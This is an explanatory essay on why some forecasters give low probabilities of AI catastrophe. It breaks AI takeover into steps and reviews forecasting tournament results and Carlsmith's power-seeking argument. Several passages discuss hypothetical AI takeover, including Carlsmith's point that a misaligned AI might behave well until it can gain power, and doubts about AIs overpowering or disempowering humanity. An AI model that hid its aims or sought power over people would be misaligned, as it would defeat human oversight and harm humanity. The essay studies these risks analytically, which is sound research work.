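# Doubts that superhuman AI could overpower humanity, and what they explain about low estimates of AI catastrophe

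## What exactly do the doubters doubt?

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity this century differ by factors of a hundred or more, even among people who have studied the question closely. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had eleven people who worried about AI and eleven skeptics argue with one another for eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the skeptics. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The researchers picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than it would be in a random sample, but both kinds of answer are common. Here, "high estimators" are people who put the chance at about 10% or more,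 and "low estimators" are people who put it at about 1% or less.

Some low estimators don't expect superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, but many expect something close to it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median AI expert and the median skilled generalist forecaster on its panel both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defines this as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nine tenths of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost, which is somewhat less than superhuman AI. Many low estimators doubt that such systems could overpower humanity, that is, take control from humans against their resistance,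 whether or not anyone dies.

Several of the best-documented low estimates come from superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The name comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament in the early 2010s. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how the winning team beat the simple average of the crowd, partly by putting its most accurate members into elite groups of "super forecasters". Rosenberg and colleagues mention one competition in which the average question stayed open for 214 days, and nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' skill carries over to questions about the year 2100. Hadshar, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to summarize the AI forecasts from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, found limited evidence that the skill extends to technical fields such as AI or to unprecedented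 events.

### Four steps

For AI to overpower humanity and bring about a lasting catastrophe, four things have to happen:

1. Superhuman AI arrives.
2. Some of it acts against human interests.
3. It succeeds in overpowering humanity.
4. The result is extinction or a permanent loss of control.

Each step presupposes the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities, where the upright bar means "given that":

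P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

Suppose two people agree that there is an 80% chance superhuman AI arrives, a 50% chance some of it turns against human interests, and a 50% chance the result is permanent if it defeats humanity. They disagree only about how likely it is to win. One puts the chance at 50% and the other at 5%.

- 0.8 × 0.5 × **0.5** × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%
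- 0.8 × 0.5 × **0.05** × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%

These two could agree completely about the pace of AI progress and the difficulty of giving machines good goals, and their estimates would still differ by a factor of ten. People can also reach the same total for different reasons. Someone who thinks hostile AI very unlikely (5% at the second step) but gives it an even chance of winning also arrives at 1%. A low estimate alone is therefore not evidence that someone doubts AI's power.

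Other writers divide the chain differently. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses three, and puts AI takeover before whether the AI's objectives fit human welfare, so its "takeover" includes benign takeovers. A probability of takeover from that chain can't be used as the third factor above, which assumes that the AI is hostile.

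That assumption is hard to keep in mind. People asked how likely a hostile AI is to win tend to go back to doubting that it would exist or be hostile, and so count the same doubt twice. The second and third steps also affect each other. Carlsmith points out that the better a misaligned system can foresee the consequences of its actions, the less often it should misbehave in ways that get it caught; it may behave well until it has a good chance of gaining power. If so, the systems that do try to gain power will be more likely to succeed than the average hostile AI, and the third factor should be higher than a guess based on that average. But clumsier systems may try too early, and their failures would put people on guard.

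### Three doubts about the third step

The **limits doubt** is the belief that intelligence beyond the human level brings too little extra power to overpower humanity. Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, gives an example that supports this doubt. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. This weakens the popular argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer.

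The **bottleneck doubt** is the belief that the need for robots, factories, experiments or time, or the constraints of geography, would stop an AI however intelligent it was. An AI with a flawless design for a combat robot would still need steel, motors and a factory, and people currently run the mines and power stations that the factory depends on. People often combine this doubt with the limits doubt. One team in the 2022 tournament, quoted by Hadshar, argued that an AI trying to create a new pathogen would need a lot of laboratory experiments, which is a bottleneck. The team also argued that it would need "significant knowledge generation - which is separate from intelligence", which is closer to a claim about limits. One way to distinguish the two doubts is to imagine that the AI already owns a working robot industry. This removes most of the reason for the bottleneck doubt without affecting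 the limits doubt.

The **balance doubt** is the belief that many AI systems with different interests would stop any one of them from taking over. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to reconstruct the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. In its reconstruction, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that an AI trying to persuade someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will screen out the attempt much as a spam filter does. LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. A person can hold the balance doubt and still think that a single superhuman AI would easily defeat a humanity without AI of its own.

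Low estimators often add that people would notice the danger and act; one of the skeptics in the 2023 study compared humanity to an immune system. This is also a doubt about the third step, but it depends on the other doubts. Noticing would not help much unless physical bottlenecks slowed the AI down, giving people time to react, or other AI systems were on their side, giving them the means. Other common reasons for a low estimate concern earlier steps. For example, some of the skeptics doubted the second step because they expected AI to remain a tool with no aims of its own.

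### Killing everyone, killing many, taking control

Low estimates of AI risk depend a good deal on the outcome being forecast. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern with other thresholds. Their skeptics' median was 0.12% for an existential catastrophe but 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, about eight times as high. The worried participants' median rose only from 20% to 32%, so the choice of outcome can change low estimates proportionally much more than high ones. The two groups were still far apart on the second outcome.

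The lowest estimates often rest on the argument that some people would survive. One skeptic in the 2023 study cited Iqaluit, a town of nearly ten thousand people in northern Canada that can be reached only by air or sea. A team in the 2022 tournament argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. These are decent reasons to doubt that AI would kill the last few thousand people, but not to doubt that it could take control. The raccoon comparison is close to a concession that it could, since raccoons survive in a world that humans run. Another skeptic wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power". In the four-step chain, arguments about survivors lower the last factor if only extinction counts, but barely change it if a permanent loss of control also counts.

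The survivor arguments leave open the possibility of disempowerment, in which nearly all humans lose the ability to decide what happens to them, even if everyone stays alive. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe for their participants as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year or a population under one million, lasting in either case for at least a million years. Under that definition, an AI ruling over eight billion well-fed people would not qualify. Carlsmith's central event is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and whether that amounts to an existential catastrophe is a separate premise. Carlsmith's probability and the skeptics' 0.12% are therefore answers to different questions.

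Nor does disempowerment require a fight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits the total probability of an existential outcome, E, according to whether it comes with some AI-driven catastrophe on the scale of civilization, C:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The second term can include gradual and permanent disempowerment without any such disaster. If people hand over one decision after another because machines make them better or more cheaply, they may never resist, and the AI would have nothing to overpower. The limits, bottleneck and balance doubts are about who would win a contest, so they are much less reassuring about a handover. Anyone who bases a low estimate on them alone has left that route out.

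### Markers, cruxes and inherited beliefs

When someone with a low estimate of AI catastrophe says that robots are decades behind, that belief may be a marker, meaning one that tends to go with low (or high) estimates, whatever the cause. It may also be a crux, meaning that the person's estimate would change if the belief did. Suppose this person saw a factory in which robots build more robots with no human help. If their estimate then rose sharply, the belief was a crux, but if they kept the same estimate and defended it with a different argument, the belief was only a marker.

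A survey that correlates beliefs with estimates can find markers but can't tell which of them are cruxes. For that, researchers ask for conditional forecasts, probabilities given on the assumption that some other event has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues collected many of these and ranked the questions by value of information: how far a person expects the answer to a question to move their estimate, weighted by how likely each answer is. They illustrate the scale with a skeptic who starts at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, this skeptic would go up to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, down to 0.41%. The two conditional forecasts, weighted by their likelihoods, have to average out to the starting point, and they do:

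0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

By the study's measure, the answer to that question would be worth 5 to 10% as much to the skeptic as knowing for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe. The measure weights an event by how likely the person thinks it is, so an event that would terrify someone with a low estimate has little value of information if that person is nearly sure it will never happen. A conditional forecast is also only a person's guess about how their view would change, and it may turn out wrong.

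A doubt may also follow from a wider outlook. Koçak and colleagues separate root disagreements from derivative ones, which disappear once the two sides settle the root. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected something similar among their participants. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Someone who assumes slow change can reach all three doubts without studying robotics or the AI industry. They would expect extra intelligence to bring gains gradually, factories to take decades, and rivals to have time to catch up.

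The probability of the third step depends heavily on whether the doubts are independent. Suppose a low estimator thinks each of the three doubts has a 70% chance of being right, and that a hostile AI would fail if any one of them is right. If the doubts are independent, the AI succeeds only when all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But if all three rest on a single conviction about how the world changes, they are right or wrong together, and the AI's chance of success is 30%.

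## How do the doubts show up in forecasting tournaments?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had people with low and high estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe work on the same questions about AI. In 2022 it ran a tournament on several threats to humanity, and in 2023 it ran the eight-week debate between eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, including superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, gave probabilities for short-term and long-term questions, and wrote out their reasons to try to persuade one another.

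Forecasters normally earn points when events show who was right, but a tournament held in 2022 couldn't wait until 2100 to score its questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The organizers therefore scored people on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. For example, a superforecaster whose own answer is 0.4% might expect the experts to say 3%, and would score better the closer the experts' actual answer was to 3%. This gives people a reason to understand the other side, though it can't show which side is right.

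Rosenberg and colleagues give the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 humans left) | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median was about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' was 25%. These ratios of medians aren't anyone's actual conditional forecast, but they suggest that the two groups had fairly similar views about whether an AI catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. They disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen at all, so arguments about survivors in remote places explain little of the gap between them.

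One of the two core disputes about AI in the written rationales was whether an advanced system would have any plausible means of causing a catastrophe. The limits doubt applies here because an AI might fail to devise a workable weapon, and the bottleneck doubt applies because it might fail to build and spread one. Worried participants in the 2023 study commonly replied that a system much smarter than humans would find methods that humans can't imagine. That is a fair objection to the argument that no method exists because nobody has described one. But it provides no positive evidence that such a method exists, so it is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

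Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. Later results haven't settled the matter. The two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

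Some critics blamed the lack of movement on the tournament itself. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also had to cover a dozen other questions, wasn't enough time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that discussion within the teams seemed to tail off. If they were right, a longer conversation with better-informed people should have brought the two sides closer.

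### Eleven against eleven

The follow-up ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues drew the skeptics from the 2022 tournament, choosing people who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, had written good rationales and had been pleasant to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the other side, they wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the study, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several of the worried participants also had strong public records in short-range forecasting.

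The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Most of the debate took place on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's view before looking for questions that might change their minds. The organizers asked the skeptics to do extra reading, a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most skeptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The skeptics therefore studied the case for worry at greater length than the worried participants studied the case against it.

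The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 still rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the skeptics' estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2% and the worried participants' from 2.4% to 55%, so the two ranges almost overlapped.

Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and the three were responding to news from outside the study, not to a skeptic's argument. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without humans immediately going extinct. That person had become less worried about extinction but still thought AI was as likely to overpower humanity.

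One skeptic raised their estimate from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a period in which AIs exert more and more control over humans but don't yet have complete superiority. They compared this to the "Thucydides trap", the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. This skeptic saw a close contest as a source of danger, whereas skeptics usually think humans will be able to stop AI if it isn't overwhelmingly stronger.

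Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups kept disagreeing. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched the other side's own account. Worried participants knew, for instance, that skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard. Some people still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and summarizing an argument takes only a fairly basic understanding of it. But Alexander's explanation, that the skeptics hadn't encountered the arguments, looks much weaker after participants spent a median of 80 hours on the project.

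### Where the written arguments clustered

Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the written disagreement about existential catastrophe fell into four areas. The last column of this table relates each area to the four-step chain: superhuman AI arrives (1), acts against humans (2), overpowers them (3), and causes extinction or a permanent loss of control (4).

| Area | What skeptics tended to argue | What worried participants tended to argue | Steps |
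|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI will develop far enough by 2100 | It needs new breakthroughs and better robots, and adoption is slow | AI will speed up AI research, and can act through people and computers | 1 and 3 |
| Whether AI will have goals that favor killing everyone | Few of the many possible goals do | Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and no human interference | 2 |
| Whether killing everyone will stay very hard | Humans are resilient and live all over the planet | A far more capable AI could reshape the world and invent new methods | 3 and 4 |
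| Whether humans will respond adequately | Developers and governments will notice the danger and act | Rules usually come after an incident, and competition discourages caution | 2 and 3 |

The heading on AI development includes the argument that AI couldn't cause extinction without big advances in robotics, and that these are unlikely by 2100. This is the bottleneck doubt expressed as a claim about dates. The groups' disagreement about "timelines" is therefore partly about robotics, since some skeptics expect machine intelligence fairly soon but think the robots will come much later.

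The case about AI's goals has little to do with whether AI could overpower humanity. The skeptics thought an AI might be indifferent to humans, that deception and violence have serious drawbacks, and that nobody had yet shown that AI systems tend to seek power. Someone persuaded by this could think that a hostile AI would win easily and still give a very low estimate of AI catastrophe.

Participants often mixed the question of whether an AI would want to wipe out humanity with the question of whether it could. In one forum exchange, a skeptic called Ike (the researchers gave everyone an alias) asked why an AI able to kill most of humanity would see the survivors as a threat. Another skeptic, Kim, argued more generally that a very powerful AI has little need to exterminate humans, while a weaker one has more need but less chance of success, so the systems that try will tend to fail.

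Kim's argument that weak, threatened AIs would be the ones to attack is the opposite of Carlsmith's suggestion that a misaligned AI might wait until it was likely to succeed. Which of them is right depends on why AIs would attack. If they attack out of fear, the attackers will be weak and threatened, as Kim argues. If they want resources that humans control, they benefit from waiting, so the attackers will tend to be strong. Kim was also discussing extermination, and an AI too strong to need that might still take control.

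### What the forecasts add

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also surveyed both groups on a wider range of outcomes. The table shows some of those results and a separate forecast on AI killing more than 60% of humanity. All percentages are medians for events by 2100.

| Outcome | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI exists but isn't widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
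| AI causes the death of more than 60% of humans within five years | 1% | 32% |
| Humans deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI deliberately causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI makes life much worse, without extinction or human intent | 2.5% | 1% |
| Year by which AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. This is close to superhuman AI, and the two groups agreed almost exactly on how likely it is. Some skeptics added that the remaining few percent of tasks could matter a great deal, as they have with self-driving cars, and that the definition leaves out physical skills. Even so, the skeptics' very low estimates of catastrophe can't come mainly from doubt that AI will become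 highly capable.

Doubt that powerful AI will be widely deployed explains little of the skeptics' low estimates. Their median probability that powerful AI would exist but not be widely deployed was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the worried group. Dividing by each group's probability that powerful AI exists at all, skeptics thought there was roughly a 23% chance (20.4 ÷ 90) that it wouldn't see wide use, against about 5% (4 ÷ 88) for the worried group. Even if AI that isn't widely deployed were perfectly safe, this would cut the skeptics' estimate by only about a quarter, while the worried group's final estimate was more than 160 times theirs. Only part of the 20.4% reflects the bottleneck doubt, because the question covered coordinated human decisions as well as high costs.

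The gap is larger in the forecasts of 60% of humanity dying, where the worried group's median was 32 times the skeptics'. On a logarithmic scale, the disagreement over this outcome, which 40% of humans can survive, is about two thirds as large as the disagreement over existential catastrophe.

A worried participant called Pascal asked on the forum why skeptics thought AI was so much more likely to kill 60% of humanity than 99.99%, and whether they thought it would be unable or unwilling to kill the rest. Ash and Gus said it would mainly be unable, while Blake and Dean gave both reasons. Skeptics also differed widely on how far apart the two chances were. Dean put them at 2.1% and 1.5%, which are nearly the same, while Hank thought 60% was four or five times as likely as full extinction. The skeptics' median forecast therefore doesn't show how much they disagreed about the chance that a catastrophe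 would leave survivors.

The skeptics' 1% includes catastrophes in which humans do the attacking. Blake, who gave 1.5%, reasoned that terrorists using AI to design a virus would count, and so would a nuclear war that started because AI had upset the balance of power. The skeptics' probability that AI itself defeats humanity and kills most people must therefore be lower than their answer to this question.

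The extinction forecasts help separate doubts about AI's ability from doubts about its intent. For humans deliberately using AI to cause extinction, the worried group's median was about 18 times the skeptics'. For AI deliberately causing extinction, it was about 800 times the skeptics', calculated from the unrounded medians. A virus has to reach the same eight billion people whoever releases it, so the difficulty of killing everyone should lower both forecasts by similar amounts. That difficulty can't easily explain why the gap is so much wider when the AI acts on its own. The most likely explanation is that the groups disagree about whether an AI would want to cause extinction. The bottleneck doubt may also explain some of the difference, since a human with an AI already has hands, money and a laboratory, while an AI acting alone may have to acquire them.

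The skeptics gave a higher chance than the worried group to a future in which AI makes life much worse, without anyone intending it, while most people stay alive. They may not have feared AI more in that respect, because the survey's outcomes excluded one another, and a person who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone has little probability left for futures in which it makes the survivors miserable. But the skeptics' median for this outcome was 2.5%, about twenty times their final estimate of an existential catastrophe, so they thought AI was far more likely to do serious and widespread harm than to wipe humanity out.

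The question about displacement comes closest to covering AI gaining power without killing people. The researchers asked when, if ever, participants would agree that AI had become the main force deciding the future and was at least as dominant over humans as humans were over other species in 2023. The skeptics' median answer was 405 years later than the worried group's. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never", which the researchers took to mean that they thought it less than 50% likely ever to happen. The median skeptic was 90% confident of powerful AI by 2100 but expected humans to stay in charge for another three and a half centuries after that.

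To find out what would take so long, the researchers read the written rationales and called three of the skeptics. Besides the leftover tasks and the possibility that people wouldn't deploy AI widely, the skeptics mentioned that robots lag behind software and that AI might run out of useful training data. Some also imagined humans and AIs gradually merging, in which case the question has no clear answer.

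This is strong evidence that many of the skeptics doubted AI's route to power. But the date is the year by which someone thinks displacement is more likely than not, so a person who answers 2450 could still give it a 10% chance by 2100. A peaceful handover would also count as displacement, and some participants said they wouldn't necessarily regard displacement as bad. Not all the skeptics doubted that AI would take power. One wrote, "When we get to vastly superintelligent AI, of course it will take power," and counted on its training to give it values friendly to humans.

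### Which doubts the skeptics voiced

In the quotations that Rosenberg and colleagues published, the skeptics voiced the bottleneck doubt far more often than the other two. They repeatedly cited the logistics of killing people all over the planet, the unreliability of robots and the time it takes to put any new technology to use. Ash was skeptical of most extinction scenarios without "crazy advancement in robotics". Dean made a similar point about AI progress itself, arguing that chip factories and data centers take years to build no matter how clever the AI that designs them is.

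The points about robots and deployment would also apply to an AI that was only trying to take control, but the points about remote settlements are mostly irrelevant to a takeover.

The limits doubt, that extra intelligence brings little extra power, rarely appears in a pure form. Among skeptics, Gus came closest. Gus thought that carrying out a plan to cause extinction mattered as much as thinking of one, and wondered whether computing power was as relevant to carrying it out, but this remark rests on the practical difficulty of execution. Ume, a worried participant, gave a clearer statement of the doubt when listing the skeptics' best arguments. One was that intelligence may not be sufficient without more data, energy and robot bodies, which is also partly a bottleneck doubt.

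The balance doubt was also rare. James imagined AIs that search for misaligned AIs, and others that check the searchers. Ike mentioned humans fighting back with AIs nearly as capable as the attacker. Kim expected friendly AIs to help with defense, and suggested that AIs would want to stop anyone from building a deadly rival. One skeptic thought that military AIs might block an AI trying to seize power if countries kept them separate from other systems.

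The fullest version again came from a worried participant, Stella, who wrote that most stories of AI killing everyone assume an AI much smarter than all other agents, including other AIs. If progress is smooth, Stella argued, many systems may have nearly equal ability, and they may have good reasons to protect the existing order. This argument depends on smooth progress, a condition the skeptics did not state in their brief remarks.

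The wording of the questions may partly explain why so few skeptics raised the balance doubt. Someone asked to explain why AI won't cause extinction naturally pictures one AI against humanity, and thinks of remote places like Iqaluit before rival AIs. The skeptics may have found the balance doubt plausible but not needed it for their argument. The quotations are therefore better evidence of which arguments came to mind first than of everything the skeptics believed.

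Even a patient conversation couldn't always show which doubt explained a low estimate. In a recorded call, a moderator asked Blake whether AI powerful enough to cause extinction was unlikely to arrive in time, or whether it might arrive but extinction would still be too hard to bring about. Blake didn't rule out either. Wesley, from the worried group, then tried to isolate the question of power by asking whether Blake would still expect humanity to survive if an alien species far cleverer than humans wanted a different atmosphere. Blake agreed that the answer would show where they differed but didn't give one, and Wesley ended the call unable to see how Blake's views added up to one chance in a thousand.

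In a more productive exchange, Pascal asked whether skeptics would change their estimates if convinced that an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said yes, and Claire thought it might matter, comparing humans to ants that people would perhaps get rid of if it took almost no effort. The difficulty of killing everyone was therefore a crux for Flint, at least, by their own account. It was tied to motive, because an AI might bother to exterminate humanity only if doing so took few resources.

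### What 22 people can show

We can't tell from the study how common these doubts are among people who give low estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues picked the skeptics partly for the quality of their written reasoning, and people who argue carefully for a low number may have different reasons from people who give one without an argument. The quotations illustrate arguments but don't show how many people hold them. With eleven people in a group, the median is one person's answer, so a figure like 2450 could have been centuries earlier or later with a slightly different set of skeptics.

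Most of the skeptics were generalist forecasters, while all the worried participants knew the field, many of them through the funder's own network. If the skeptics talked more about slow adoption, that may reflect the habits of good forecasters as much as anything specific to low estimates of AI risk. The skeptics were writing in the spring of 2023, and some might argue differently now.

The study was small, but it shows that low estimates of AI catastrophe don't require ignorance of the arguments or disbelief in AI progress. Several participants who had spent weeks on the subject and could state the opposing case well thought powerful AI was very likely this century and an existential catastrophe very unlikely. They gave several reasons, about AI's goals and human responses as well as AI's power. The study didn't collect the one number that would separate these reasons, which is the chance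 they gave that a hostile superhuman AI would win.

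## How much of the gap between estimates comes from this one step?

Another project came close to asking forecasters how likely a hostile AI would be to win. Superforecasters gave a probability for each premise in Carlsmith's argument for AI catastrophe, including the one in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity. Carlsmith had already assigned probabilities to the same premises, so we can see where the two sides disagree and by how much.

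### Six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to predict what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system can fall well short of superhuman AI, because it only has to outperform the best humans at some of these tasks.

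Each premise has a deadline of 2070 and assumes that the earlier ones are true. The percentages are Carlsmith's from 2021.

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
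4. High-impact failures: some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe, here meaning an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilization (95%).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

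Carlsmith asked readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". The total ranged from about 1% with low values for all the premises to about 40% with high values. By May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%, but the note announcing the change gives no new figures for the individual premises, so any comparison has to use the 2021 ones.

The disempowerment premise most closely matches the third step of the four-step chain, in which AI overpowers humanity. Carlsmith's 40% is a compromise between two considerations. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of defeating humanity, and people might well contain the problem, especially if AI were improving slowly. But a world in which misaligned systems had already done that much harm would be in serious trouble.

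### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract for the forecasting company Good Judgment to review the argument. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them AI experts, gave their forecasts separately in September 2022. They then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their judgments. Forecasters made their final updates in May 2023.

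| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, September 2022 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 | Carlsmith ÷ May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 0.7 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 8 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.4 |
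| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | 5 |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their May medians gives a 42% chance that all three are true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They were much less worried about the fourth, high-impact failures, in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage. Including it brings the probabilities close together, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. Adding the disempowerment premise lowers them to 0.5% and 5%, respectively.

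One way to divide up the gap is to count how many times Carlsmith's number has to be halved to reach the superforecasters'. This is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, and unlike the ratios themselves, the halvings add up. Disempowerment takes exactly three, from 40% to 20% to 10% to 5%. High-impact failures take 1.4 and catastrophe takes 1.2, so disempowerment's share of the last three premises is:

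3 ÷ (1.4 + 3 + 1.2) ≈ 0.53, or about half

Together, the first three premises narrow the gap by one halving. Over all six premises the net gap is 4.6 halvings, and disempowerment alone equals about 65% of it. Disempowerment's share is similar in the September 2022 medians, at 52% of the gap over the last three premises and 62% over all six, even though the superforecasters' figure for it was then almost three times as high. Its large share therefore doesn't depend on the superforecasters' final figure of 5%.

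### Why "about half" is a rough answer

The superforecasters' May medians multiply to 0.5% for the last three premises and 0.2% for all six, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. In September the product was 0.9%, higher than the overall median of 0.3%. The product of the medians can differ from the median for the whole argument because the middle answer to each question can come from a different person. Suppose three people judge a two-step argument. One gives the steps 100% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 100%, and the third gives 10% to both. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, but two of the three people think the whole argument has a 10% chance of being true.

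The superforecasters' published total was a fifth of Carlsmith's, a smaller gap than the eightfold one on disempowerment alone. The decomposition shows where the typical answers diverge, but it can't show how far the superforecasters' overall estimate would rise if they agreed with Carlsmith about disempowerment.

The premises also don't separate doubts about AI's power as cleanly as their names suggest. An AI system needs considerable power to do a trillion dollars of damage, so someone who doubts that AI could get that power may already have given a lower estimate for the premise about high-impact failures. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the argument for Open Philanthropy, found the two premises hard to judge separately. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he suggests skipping the trillion-dollar premise and estimating disempowerment directly. Combining the two premises gives 26% for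 Carlsmith and 1.25% for the superforecasters. The disempowerment premise alone accounts for about half of the gap over the last three premises, and the combined premise accounts for more than three quarters.

Doubts about power can affect the catastrophe premise too. Another reviewer, Aschenbrenner (2021), gave disempowerment 20% in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, mainly because of the balance doubt, that other AI systems and rival powers would keep a dangerous system in check. Aschenbrenner then gave only 50% for catastrophe, partly for the same reason, arguing that if people can stop any AI with really bad goals, the AIs that do take over will mostly be ones people didn't try hard to stop, with goals only slightly different from ours. Carlsmith disagreed, expecting that in most cases people would want to stop the takeover but fail. Some superforecasters may have reasoned as Aschenbrenner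 did, so part of their low figure for catastrophe may also come from doubts about AI's power. Others may have thought that a world run by AIs could be a good one, which is more a question of ethics than of forecasting.

But a forecaster may give disempowerment a low probability for reasons that have little to do with how powerful AI is. Humanity's loss of power has to be permanent and happen by 2070, so someone who expects APS systems in 2060 may think too little time is left.

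The 5% may also be a poor guide to what the superforecasters think about stronger AI. They gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by then, so many of the futures they had in mind must contain APS systems but no AGI. A person could expect humans to defeat a system that excels at hacking and persuasion but lose to one that is better than they are at nearly everything.

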